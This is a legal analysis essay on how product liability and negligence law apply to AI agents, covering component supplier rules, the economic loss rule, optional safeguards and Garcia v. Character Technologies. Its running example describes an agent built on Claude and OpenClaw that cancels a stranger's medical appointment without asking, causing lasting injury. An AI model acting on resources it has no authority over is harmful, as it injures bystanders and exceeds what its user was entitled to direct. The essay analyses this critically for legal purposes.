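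More rulings on AI models should follow. In February 2026 a judge grouped suits against OpenAI as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the group. A separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns the killing of a ChatGPT user's mother, who, like the patient, was a bystander. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April the judge let the strict liability and negligence claims continue. But the dispute was about whether to wait for the state courts, so the ruling doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT is a product.

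### Is there a commercial seller?

CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, an online casebook chapter, reproduces the Restatement rule that strict liability applies to a defendant "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Under Section 20, this includes sellers, businesses that lease products, and anyone who supplies a product in a commercial transaction to promote its use or "some other commercial activity". A company can therefore be strictly liable even if it charged nothing for the product.

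If a court accepts a hosted model as a product, Anthropic has no real argument that it doesn't distribute one, because it charges for access to Claude and renting out a product is an ordinary way of distributing it. The deployer distributes nothing, so the patient can sue him only for negligence.

A volunteer who publishes code for free should also avoid product liability. Steinberger's first version involved no commercial transaction, unless the evidence showed that he was using it to promote a business. The lack of a commercial transaction also helps him argue that the code was not a product, since section 19 requires commercial distribution.

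Suppose a start-up gives its framework away and charges $20 a month to run it on its own servers. The free version brings in customers, much as a free sample does, and the Restatement's commentary treats giveaways that form part of a sales promotion as distribution. The start-up's lawyers might point instead to the commentary's example of a grocer who lends shoppers a cart. The grocer is not strictly liable for the cart because it is only a convenience for people who come to buy food, whereas the framework is what the start-up's customers come for. If the deployer in the clinic case had downloaded the free version and never paid for hosting, the start-up could argue that it had no commercial dealings with him. I would not expect that to work, since a free sample is part of a sales promotion even when the person who takes it buys nothing.

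The same question arises for Nvidia's NemoClaw and Meta's Muse Glimmer. In each case the patient would have to show which money-making business the free release was meant to promote. That is probably easier to show for Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such software.

A foundation with corporate sponsors is the hardest case, and the nearest precedent favours the foundation. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man whom New Jersey had released before trial allegedly killed a stranger, and the victim's mother sued the charitable foundation behind the risk-assessment tool that the state's courts used. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the tool was not a product under section 19, as ALI's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) records. The court gave two reasons: the foundation did not distribute the tool commercially,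 and the tool supplied information and recommendations.

The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and the patient could try to distinguish it. OpenClaw's foundation takes money from OpenAI, which sells models that run inside the framework, so she could argue that the free software promotes its donor's business. The argument is weaker in her case because the deployer was paying Anthropic, and OpenAI earned nothing from him. The foundation would face a greater risk of liability if it sold hosting, support or certification.

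### Does the loss count?

Under section 21 of the Restatement, a victim can recover financial losses only if they result from harm to her own body, certain harms to another person (such as a spouse's death), or damage to her property other than the defective product itself. Lawyers call the exclusion of other financial losses the *economic loss rule*.

The rule has two justifications. The first is that buyers and sellers can deal with a disappointing product in their contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a tort claim over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, and left the parties to their contracts and warranties. Bystanders have no contract, so the second justification matters more for them. Financial losses spread much further than physical ones. A crash that closes a bridge may injure two people and cost thousands of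 others a day's business, and courts have been unwilling to make one defendant pay them all.

A product liability claim over the gym incident fails, no matter how bad the agent's design was, because the stranger suffered no injury and nothing she owned was damaged. A waitlist place that she can't sell or transfer is hardly property, and even if she could put a price on the missed class, the loss would be purely financial.

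The patient passes the test because her illness did lasting damage to her body. She can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. If her illness had not worsened and she had only lost a day's pay rearranging the appointment, she would be in the same position as the gym member. The same command sent through the same flaw can therefore lead to a large claim or none, depending on whose booking it cancels.

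An agent that wipes a stranger's files would be a less clear case. Courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about whether stored data is tangible property, and a product claim for lost files could raise the same dispute.

### Negligence without a sale

A defendant who escapes product liability can still be liable for negligence, which requires neither a product nor a sale. In the California social media litigation, for example, the judge dismissed the product claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms. According to SCOCAblog, the product claims never reached the jury, although the law firm Epstein Becker Green described the verdict as a jury applying product liability logic to an algorithm.

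Design and warning claims already resemble negligence, so the patient would mainly lose the ordinary-consumer test of a defect, in states that use it. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the ChatGPT cases, rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The patient would also have to show what each defendant did wrong, with less access to the defendants' records than they have.

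A provider that calls its model a service may also have to meet the standards of the profession whose work the model does, if courts accept claims like the one in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. Epstein Becker Green points to this case, filed in March 2026, in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

Giving software away does not rule out negligence liability either. The 1965 Restatement's rule on dangerous goods applies to anyone who sells, gives or lends them, knows of a danger that users are unlikely to notice, and fails to warn about it. A court would have to extend that rule from physical goods to code, but a volunteer who knew that his agent cancelled strangers' bookings and published it without a warning would have a weak argument against doing so.

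The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers of qualifying non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or recklessness. It does not shield the organisation itself. An unpaid code contributor to OpenClaw's foundation could try to rely on the Act. Steinberger could not have done so while he was publishing the software on his own, and a contributor whose employer pays for the work would struggle to.

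### Whether the law should spare unpaid authors

Schneier argued in 2008 that people who give software away should not be liable when it is insecure, because they have no business relationship with its users. He expected companies that sell free software with support to take on the liability and charge for it. The Biden administration's 2023 *National Cybersecurity Strategy* similarly called for holding software companies responsible, but not the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. The European Union's new directive exempts non-commercial open-source software.

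Those two American proposals assume that a company stands between the volunteer and the victim, as a bank does when it uses a volunteer's small library in its website. But in the clinic case, a private individual downloaded and ran a complete agent framework that no company had packaged, tested or charged for. Anthropic supplied the model but had no control over the framework's defaults.

The traditional reasons for strict liability also apply poorly to volunteers. Roger Traynor, the California judge who did most to establish it, argued in 1944 that manufacturers can insure against injuries and treat the cost as part of doing business. Volunteers who give software away can't recover that cost through prices and probably have no insurance. Many would stop publishing if they could face a claim for a stranger's lasting injury, and the public would lose useful code along with dangerous code.

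Traynor's other reasons weigh against exempting free software. He wanted responsibility to fall where it would most reduce danger, and he stressed that victims cannot protect themselves. The patient would have been just as helpless if the deployer had paid for OpenClaw. Sharkey does not discuss volunteers, but her approach would also make it hard to defend an exemption for a popular framework. She favours placing liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, and a framework builder can change a default once for every new installation. Mitruka's article adds a reason to distrust the word "free", since social media companies charge their users nothing and earn billions from advertising.

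The case for an exemption is much stronger for a hobbyist than for a foundation with a full-time staff. A hobbyist could rarely pay for a lasting injury, so the patient loses little if he is exempt. If the foundation were exempt, she would lose a defendant with money and the ability to fix the software, and companies would have a reason to release their riskiest code through a non-profit.

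## When a component supplier answers for the finished product

Even if a court accepts that Claude is a product and that Anthropic sells it, the patient still has to explain why Anthropic should pay for something Claude could not have done alone. OpenClaw sent the command to the clinic, running on the deployer's computer and using his login. Anthropic would argue that it made one component of a product that other people assembled, and American courts have long been more lenient toward component makers than toward makers of finished products.

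Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) covers the *component supplier*, a business that sells or distributes a part for someone else's product. The supplier is liable for an injury from the finished product if the component is "defective in itself" and that defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates in the integration of the component" into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A victim who cannot prove all the elements of either ground has a product claim only against the *integrator*, the party that combined the parts into a working product.

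Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 2001 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*. Justice Drowota wrote that every court presented with the underlying doctrine had accepted it.

### Why courts spare the makers of sound parts

The Tennessee case arose at a Memphis microwave oven factory. Each of its Komatsu metal presses had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something breaks it. Another company's engineers laid out the line to the factory's specifications and put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line would run only with that curtain switched off. When a worker reached in to clear a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed the worker's hand. Although a Komatsu technician had installed the press, the federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu, partly because the press itself was sound.

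To prevent that accident, Komatsu would have had to study the drawing of a production line it had not designed. The Restatement's commentary calls liability in such cases "unjust and inefficient", because the supplier would need enough expertise to review the decisions of a business that is already responsible for the whole product. A supplier with thousands of customers would have to do this for each of them. In 1993 a federal appeals court reasoned the same way about the supplier of a chain in a machine for cleaning chitterlings. A jury had awarded the injured woman $1.25 million, but Judge Magill agreed that the supplier had no duty to warn about a machine it had not helped design. Another court, which Drowota quotes, saw too little public benefit in giving plaintiffs "an additional pocket to look to for recovery".

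A supplier may not be liable even if it knows what the buyer plans to do. In an earlier Tennessee case, a furnace maker knew how a foundry planned to install its furnace. The installation left an open pit around the furnace, and a worker fell in. The court ruled for the furnace maker because the furnace heated and stored metal as it should. That ruling weakens one of the patient's better arguments, that Anthropic knew people were running Claude inside OpenClaw.

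The buyers in these cases, though, were industrial companies with engineers or contractors to design the finished system, while the deployer in the clinic case had only a set-up wizard.

### The pulley maker and the distributor

In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co., Inc* (1999), Justice Goldberg recounts a case that ended differently for two suppliers of parts for the same conveyor belt. A Rhode Island recycling plant hired a welder to build the conveyor from parts. The conveyor had no guard over the nip point, where the belt meets the pulley, and in 1993 it crushed a supervisor's arm so badly that he lost it at the elbow. He sued Emerson Power Transmission, which made the pulley, and Colmar, which sold the plant most or all of the parts.

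The Rhode Island Supreme Court let the claim against Colmar go ahead. The welder had told Colmar how long the conveyor would be and how fast it should run, and Colmar had worked out what he needed and picked the manufacturers. There was also some evidence that Colmar and the plant had developed earlier belts together. A jury could call all this substantial participation, even though the pulley had gone straight from its maker to the plant.

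Emerson had no dealings with the plant, and three of the five justices ruled in its favor. They reasoned that a pulley is harmless on its own, and they would not require its maker to add a safeguard that a sophisticated buyer had not ordered and would not need if it guarded the belt. Justice Goldberg would have sent the claim to a jury. Emerson made another version of the pulley to order, with steel welded around its open wings, and Goldberg thought this might be a reasonable alternative design that made the ordinary pulley defective in itself.

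Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, observed that the decisions in this area often look "confused and contradictory" on the surface. An older one points the other way. In *DeSantis v. Parker Feeders* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that a jury could find parts of a cattle feeder defective because the seller supplied them without a cover or a strong warning to fit one. The seller said nobody could have foreseen the injured boy's game of hiding squirt guns, but it had advertised that "Even a child can do your feeding". A provider that advertises its model for running agents would have similar trouble denying that it expected people to attach tools.

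### Whether Claude is defective in itself

Anthropic would compare Claude to the pulley. Claude produces text, and without tools it cannot cancel an appointment, just as a pulley on a shelf cannot trap an arm. On this view, the danger arises when OpenClaw turns the text into a command.

The patient can reasonably answer that a model is unlike a pulley. Any pulley forms a nip point when a belt runs over it, so the obvious remedy was a guard around the finished conveyor. But the Shandong University experiment found that models behaved differently in the same framework, so a good deal of an agent's behaviour comes with the model. The experiment tested attacks rather than ordinary tasks, but the same is probably partly true of ordinary tasks.

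In a later Texas case, *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, Carter describes an inverter, a device that controls the speed of a motor, which the aluminium company Alcoa had built into a machine for winding scrap. A switch on Alcoa's control panel sometimes failed and sent the inverter a signal to start fast when the operator had selected slow. The inverter correctly followed that signal. In the clinic case, Claude received no such signal. The deployer asked for an earlier appointment, and OpenClaw provided a tool that could reach the booking system. The decision to use that tool on a stranger's reservation first appeared in Claude's output.

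Running the same harmless request through several frameworks would help settle the question. If Claude cancels strangers' bookings in most of them, the tendency comes from Claude. If it does so only in OpenClaw, perhaps because OpenClaw's instructions encourage it or leave out something Claude needs, the problem comes from the combination. Aikido's test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the patient has the burden of proof.

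She must also show that the tendency is a defect. In states that require a reasonable alternative design, she must identify a version of Claude that would have left her appointment alone and still been useful. Steinberger's remark that the newest models usually reject such behaviour would help her if a suitable one existed at the time. Aikido's view that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals would also help. Anthropic could reply, citing the *Buonanno* majority, that the deployer could have chosen a safer setting and didn't. But the majority was discussing a safeguard that a properly guarded conveyor would not need, whereas care with other people's bookings is useful in almost any agent that handles bookings.

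Anthropic's better reply is that Claude can't always tell whose booking it may cancel. A clinic's receptionist might use the same model to cancel patients' appointments, and a version that refused would be useless to her. The patient should therefore make the narrower claim that Claude cancelled a reservation without asking, when the conversation suggested that it belonged to someone else and nothing suggested that the deployer had authority over it. The strength of that claim depends on what the booking system had sent back, which is another reason to find the transcript.

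In product liability, the malfunction doctrine helps plaintiffs who can't identify what went wrong. A jury may infer a defect if the product failed in a way that ordinarily happens only when something is defective. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to allow a similar inference in negligence claims about AI models. This would help the patient if she sued a company that sold the complete agent, but if she sued Anthropic, she would still have to show that the failure was in Claude and not in OpenClaw or in the way the two fit together.

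The date at which the product is judged also matters. In *Buonanno*, Goldberg judged the pulley as it was "at the time of sale or distribution". For downloadable weights, that is presumably when the developer released them or when the deployer got his copy. A hosted model has no obvious equivalent. The patient could argue that Anthropic supplies its product again with every reply, so everything it had learned about the model by April counts against it. Anthropic would argue that the product is the model version it released in February. The patient's view fits the facts better, because Anthropic could still have changed or withdrawn the model in April, whereas Emerson could do nothing about a pulley it had already shipped.

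### Which dealings count as participation

If Claude is not defective, the patient must show that Anthropic helped design the combination. The Restatement's commentary gives three examples of this substantial participation. The integrator may ask the supplier to design a part specifically for its product, or to help change the product to accept the part. Or the supplier may play a substantial role in deciding which part suits the product best. A supplier does not substantially participate merely by building a part to the buyer's specifications or by giving technical advice about the part.

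Offering a public API falls well short of this. Anthropic offers the same API to every paying customer and doesn't need to know what they are building. Similarly, the Texas court treated Toshiba's inverter as a general-purpose part because buyers also used it to run fans, conveyors, water pumps and rock crushers.

Supplying an integration guide usually doesn't count as substantial participation either. Toshiba had supplied a 46-page manual with wiring diagrams and a toll-free number for questions, and the injured worker and his wife argued that Alcoa had followed the manual. A jury awarded them $430,610, but the appeals court held that a generic manual could not, as a matter of law, amount to substantial participation. A guide written for one framework would be riskier for the provider, especially if it recommended settings that let the agent act without approval. Drowota reasoned that a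 buyer's use of a part is not abnormal when the manufacturer recommended that use.

Training a model to use tools is harder to classify. Anthropic trains Claude to write tool calls, which are useless without a framework to carry them out. But in *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court observed that most components are meant to work inside a finished product. General training in tool use looks like designing a seat that fits a car. Training a model on OpenClaw's own tools, at the request of OpenClaw's builders, would come much closer to the commentary's example of a part designed for one product.

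*Bearint* also limits how far a plaintiff can rely on joint engineering. Working with the integrator on the part was not enough in that case to make the supplier answer for the finished product, whereas Colmar's calculations concerned the whole conveyor. If a provider's engineers helped a framework builder decide which commands need approval, or what information the model receives about a booking's owner, they would be making decisions about the finished agent. Exchanging a few emails about an API bug would not amount to making such decisions.

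The oddest case is a model provider that hires a framework's author, as OpenAI did with Steinberger, who still directs OpenClaw's technical work. That doesn't make OpenAI a component supplier in the clinic case, because the deployer was using Claude. If the deployer had used an OpenAI model, the patient could argue that an OpenAI employee was deciding how OpenAI's part fits into the product. She would have to show that Steinberger makes those decisions as part of his job rather than in his own time. OpenAI would also argue that it can't have participated in choices he made before he joined in February 2026.

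The participation claim against Anthropic looks weak. The known facts are a public API, a customer with a key, and the April cut-off. The cut-off shows that Anthropic controlled the supply of its model, but not that it had any influence over OpenClaw's design.

### Whether OpenClaw is the finished product or another part

A court applying section 5 also has to decide what the finished product is. It could be OpenClaw, with Claude as a component, or it could be an agent that the deployer put together, with both as components.

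If OpenClaw is the finished product, its builder is the integrator. The builder wrote the wizard that connects a model, and decided how the model's replies become commands and whether anyone approves them first. The maker of a finished product is generally liable for defects in the parts it bought as well as for its own design, as Buick was for a wheel made by another company. The patient could then blame the builder both for the missing approval prompt and for Claude's behaviour. The builder would object that Buick chose its wheels and could inspect them, whereas OpenClaw comes without a model and nobody can test it with every model users might connect.

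The patient is worse off if the builder is a foundation or volunteer that doesn't distribute software commercially, because the integrator then escapes strict liability altogether. Section 5 also protects Anthropic if Claude is sound and Anthropic took no part in the integration. The deployer sells nothing. The patient then has no one to sue under product liability, even though the agent is obviously unsafe, and can only sue for negligence.

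If OpenClaw is also a component, the deployer is the integrator, as Alcoa was for its winding machine, and OpenClaw's builder can claim the protection of section 5 alongside Anthropic. That protection might not help much, because the patient would argue that the missing approval prompt is a defect in the framework itself. The builder could respond, as Emerson did, that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects a model. The patient could then argue that the builder participated in the integration. Colmar only worked out which parts a conveyor needed, whereas OpenClaw's builder wrote the software that performs the integration and chose the settings that apply afterward.

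Anthropic's position barely changes because it is a component supplier on either view, and the patient still has to prove that Claude was defective or that Anthropic participated in integrating it into the agent. The choice of view matters mainly to the framework builder and to a deployer whom a court might treat as the agent's designer.

The better answer probably depends on who designed the point where the danger arises. In *Buonanno* that was where the belt met the pulley. In an agent it is where a model's text becomes a command to somebody else's system. OpenClaw's builder designed that point, while the deployer in the clinic case contributed an API key, a login and a request, so treating him like Alcoa, which had designed its own control panel, makes little sense. A hospital whose staff write their own tools and approval rules around OpenClaw is much more like Alcoa, and is the natural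 integrator. Nvidia's NemoClaw is an easier case because Nvidia bundles the framework with its own models. Nvidia is therefore both supplier and integrator of that package, and under section 5 it could not blame one for the other.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court has already applied these rules to a company accused of supplying the model behind a chatbot. In its 21 May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a claim against Google as a component supplier go ahead. The order is best known for treating the Character.AI app as a product.

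Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start their own company. In May 2023, Google agreed to supply Character Technologies with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

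Google denied that it had made or distributed Character.AI. It also argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in the app or show that Google had substantially participated in putting one there. The judge accepted part of this argument, reasoning that Google had supplied no component if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied other drug companies' label text.

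But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development. On the question of Google's participation, the judge relied on the allegation that Google's cloud service and specialised chips had been necessary to build and maintain the product. The judge called this a "considerable level of involvement" and contrasted it with the car seats in *Bearint*. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which Garcia said had led her son to read too much into what the chatbots wrote.

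The court made these rulings on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and ask only whether they make a plausible claim. Nobody had proved that Google built the model or helped to integrate it, and nobody will in this case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January and that the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) adds that the agreement included the two founders and that the defendants had settled four other cases. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), so a similar plaintiff today would have even more reason to want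 Google in the case.

### How far Garcia reaches

Goldman, who notes that he is not a product liability specialist, fears that the order could make any model developer strictly liable once it offers a model for others to build on. Developers might then sell only their own finished products, shutting out the independent companies that build on their models. That would be a serious harm, but the order doesn't go that far. Garcia described a model that began inside Google, engineers who took their knowledge with them, and a cloud partnership with one particular company. Anthropic's dealings with OpenClaw's users don't resemble that relationship.

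The order's reasoning on participation could expose hosted model providers to liability. If supplying computing power is enough, a provider such as Anthropic is at some risk, because it supplies both the model and the computing power for every step an agent takes. But almost any online product would fail without computing power, and supplying it seems closer to supplying electricity than to designing an app. The judge gave a better reason for Google's potential liability a few pages later, when discussing a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted a wrong. Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers, and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. The judge contrasted this with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where terrorists had used the platforms "just like everyone else". A provider that sells standard access is closer to Twitter's position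 than to Google's.

The distinction between published technology and a supplied part also matters for open models. A developer that publishes a research paper probably hasn't supplied a component to a company that builds something similar, but one that publishes weights has released the part that the deployer runs. The developer that publishes weights would therefore have to rely on the other limits in section 5, and on any argument it can make from having given the part away.

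The *Garcia* order supports the
view that a carefully drafted component claim can survive long enough for the plaintiff to demand the developer's documents, which has practical value because defendants often settle at that point. This is weaker than Raqda Sayidali's conclusion, in a commentary on the case, that existing law seems flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new doctrines. *Garcia* also concerned what a chatbot said, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on an AI agent's act as such.

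### Factors for an AI value chain

The fullest attempt to apply the component cases to AI is Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), published in the *Journal of Tort Law*. She divides an AI system's life into at least three stages, programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and draws on the law about suppliers of raw materials and components to decide who should pay when a system causes harm. She proposes that courts consider the actors' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use and risk, and how far each actor participated in the harmful outcome.

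In the clinic case, these factors don't all favour the same party. Expertise and foreseeability count against Anthropic, which knows far more about Claude than anyone else and had reported overly eager behaviour in computer use when it released the model. It is less clear where a safeguard would be most efficient. Anthropic could train the model to ask first, which would protect people in every framework, but OpenClaw's builder could add a pause that works even when the training fails. Context counts against the deployer, the only one of the three who knew before the agent started that it would be dealing with medical appointments. All three participated in the outcome, since Claude generated the command, OpenClaw ran it and the deployer set the goal.

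Botero Arcila's factors suit the case better than a strict reading of section 5 in one respect, because a court could consider what Anthropic should have foreseen even if Anthropic had no hand in OpenClaw's design. But the factors make outcomes much harder to predict. They have no weights, so two judges could easily reach opposite results on the same facts, whereas a provider can ask its lawyers whether a planned partnership would cross section 5's thresholds. An agent framework also fits awkwardly into the three stages, because its builder neither trains the model nor deploys the agent.

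She went further in a related report for the Mozilla Foundation's policy work. According to Mozilla's summary (2025), the report recommends that everyone along the chain share liability where a victim can show fault, and that rules give victims better access to evidence and ease or shift their burden of proof. Product liability or another strict rule would apply in some cases. Help with evidence might benefit the patient more than a favourable reading of section 5, since most of the relevant records are on other people's computers.

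### Parts that keep changing

A more basic objection is that the component cases concern parts that stay the same. A pulley will work the same way next year as it does today, and an engineer can predict what will happen when a belt runs over it. *Product Liability Law and AI* (2024) argues that product liability assumes physical objects moving along an organised, linear chain, and that AI also makes it harder to assign each party a separate sphere of risk. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026), each participant in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages, so the parties may not know what they are combining.

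The framework experiments support this objection, because switching the model from Kimi K2 to K2.5 reversed which framework was safer, OpenClaw or Claude Code. A model update could therefore make the safer framework the more dangerous one without any change to the framework's own code. The question of whether the model or the framework was "defective in itself" may then have no good answer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers the best reply. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and would hold whoever controls a layer responsible for its failure. A downstream company would not be responsible for layers it can't control merely because it was named the system's owner. This fits the reasons behind section 5, which concern knowledge and control and don't depend on a part staying the same. Emerson lost control of its pulley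 when it shipped it, but Anthropic keeps control of a hosted model throughout, so the model's capacity to change is a reason to expect more of Anthropic. A framework builder that releases updates has similar control over its own code.

Downloadable weights are closer to the pulley, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have. If someone downstream retrains them to refuse less, the part that causes the injury is no longer the one the developer released. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reaches the same result even for a model offered through an API. It argues that if someone downstream removes the safety guardrails, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise.

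Knowing who controls each layer doesn't settle who is liable for a failure that comes only from combining the layers, as in the Kimi results. Section 5 assigns that failure to the integrator, on the assumption that the integrator tests the assembled product. A company such as Nvidia can retest its package whenever a part changes, but a man booking his own medical appointment won't, and he may not even know that the model or framework has changed since he last used it.

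## Missing safeguards, disabled safeguards and warnings

Nobody had tested Claude and OpenClaw together on the clinic's booking system, and nothing paused the agent before it cancelled the patient's appointment. Her most concrete complaint is that somebody should have made the agent pause first. Each defendant can reply that this was someone else's job, an argument American judges have often heard from makers of trucks, presses and meat grinders. Those cases also involve buyers who removed a guard and makers who relied on a warning.

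### Who has to install the safety device

In February 1973 Jesus Garcia Verge was working behind a refuse truck on St. Croix when the driver reversed without warning, pinned him against a full garbage can and broke his leg. Ford had built the cab and chassis, a multi-purpose model called the F-700. Another company, Leach, had shortened the chassis and mounted a refuse compactor on it. Neither company had installed a buzzer that sounds when the truck reverses. Leach settled before trial, and a jury awarded Verge $75,000 against Ford.

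In the Third Circuit's *Verge v. Ford Motor Co* (1978), Judge Higginbotham accepted that a refuse truck without a buzzer was defective and asked which company should have installed one. He considered trade custom (the stage at which the industry usually fits the device), the companies' relative expertise, and the stage at which fitting it was most practical. The evidence on custom was inconclusive, because Verge's expert never gave a clear answer and Leach's president could speak only for his own company. On expertise, Leach had been in the refuse vehicle business since 1932, while nothing showed that Ford had ever installed such a buzzer. Practicality also favoured Ford, because another buyer might fit a flat bed that leaves the rear view clear and makes a buzzer pointless. The court overturned the verdict against Ford, adding in a footnote that it was not suggesting Ford couldn't foresee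 the conversion, only that Leach was much better placed to deal with it.

Anthropic can use most of this reasoning, which fits with the later protection for component suppliers in section 5 of the Restatement. Many of Claude's customers use it to translate contracts or summarise reports, and an approval prompt would do nothing for them. OpenClaw's builder knows which tools its software offers, and it wrote the code that turns a reply into a command, which is where the prompt has to go. Custom would need proper evidence this time, such as an expert's survey of how many popular frameworks ask before acting by default.

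The same factors count against Anthropic if the missing safeguard belongs inside the model, since only Anthropic can train Claude to ask before it cancels other people's reservations. *Verge* therefore helps Anthropic defend against a claim about the missing prompt, but not one about Claude's training.

OpenClaw's builder would try to use the same argument against the deployer, who could have switched approvals on. But the deployer had no expertise comparable to Leach's four decades of experience with refuse trucks. Higginbotham also distinguished a New Jersey case, *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), about a punch press sold without a safety device. There was evidence in that case that one device could have made the press safe for all its uses, so the maker could not escape liability by expecting its customer to install one.

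To bring OpenClaw within *Bexiga*, the patient needs a confirmation prompt that suits nearly everything people do with the framework. She could propose a pause before any request that changes data on an outside service. Web interfaces usually mark those requests differently from requests that only read data, so the framework would not have to identify which requests involve appointments. The builder would object that a busy agent sends many such requests and that its owner would soon approve them without reading them. That is a real drawback, and I suspect the design claim would depend on it.

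### When a seller may leave a safeguard optional

The builder's other defence is that approvals were available all along. Concetta Scarangella, a school bus driver on Long Island, faced a similar defence from Thomas Built Buses after a colleague reversed a bus into her in their employer's yard in 1988. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an option, and the employer had declined it. The employer's president, who had worked there for over 30 years, testified that the alarm "screams" and that the yard's neighbours were already unhappy about noise. He told his drivers to sound the horn instead.

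In the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the state's highest court agreed that her claim about the missing alarm should not go to a jury. The same court restated the test twenty years later in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*. A product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if:

- the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the device is available;
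- the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal circumstances of use;
- the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how he plans to use the product.

OpenClaw easily satisfies the condition about normal use, since an agent that sorts its owner's notes hardly needs a prompt. The conditions about the buyer are much harder to meet when the buyer is a deployer who accepted the defaults in a set-up wizard. New York courts have found a factual dispute where an employer testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was an option, so a line in the documentation may not help the builder if the deployer never read it. The deployer also needs information to weigh the risk. The bus company's president knew what can happen when a bus reverses in a crowded yard, but a deployer would need some idea of how often Claude cancels other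 people's bookings, and even Aikido's rough measurement came four months after the gym incident.

The main drawback of each safeguard is annoyance, since the alarm bothers the neighbours and the prompt bothers the deployer. But the bus company had its own employees to protect, whereas the deployer gets a faster agent while a stranger bears the risk. *Fasolas* suggests that this doesn't disqualify the deployer from choosing on the stranger's behalf, though one might expect it to.

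Elias Fasolas died when a tree slid past the bucket of a small loader he had rented and into its open cab. The rental store had bought the loader for about $22,000 without an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A lower court held that the manufacturer could not rely on the store's choice, partly because the person who made it was in no danger from the machine. The Court of Appeals rejected that reasoning and ordered a new trial. Chief Judge DiFiore noted that people often buy products for others to use, and that a store can control whom it rents to and for what purpose. Judge Rivera, dissenting, would have applied the exception only if the ultimate user, or someone in the chain of distribution who controls the conditions of use, knows enough to weigh the risk. Even under her test, a well-informed deployer could decline the safeguard and leave a bystander unprotected.

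The test should favour providers more when the optional safeguard is a filter that a business customer can add or drop. A hospital group whose security staff read about a filter and decide against it closely resembles the bus company. A firm that rents out hosted agents to the public is more like the rental store, so a jury would want to know what the firm had learned about its customers' plans. DiFiore also rejected an expert's view that every loader bound for the rental market needs every available safety device, because the loader in that case accepts up to 150 attachments, some with their own protective equipment. A provider could make the same argument against a demand to run every filter on every account.

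The deployer's request looked harmless, so these points would matter little to the patient unless she could identify a filter that would have flagged the cancellation as suspicious.

### When the buyer takes the guard off

In 1971, a moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The machine's manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a safety gate with switches that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's plastic window so that it could pass a continuous nylon cord through and mould beads onto it. The hole let a hand reach the moulds with the gate shut. Reed-Prentice knew about this practice. Its representatives had seen earlier machines with the same hole, and the company had told Plastic Jewel in a letter that it would not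 change the design.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a jury put 40% of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, but the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. The court held that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe when it leaves its hands, but is not liable if a buyer then destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Lawyers call this the substantial modification defence.

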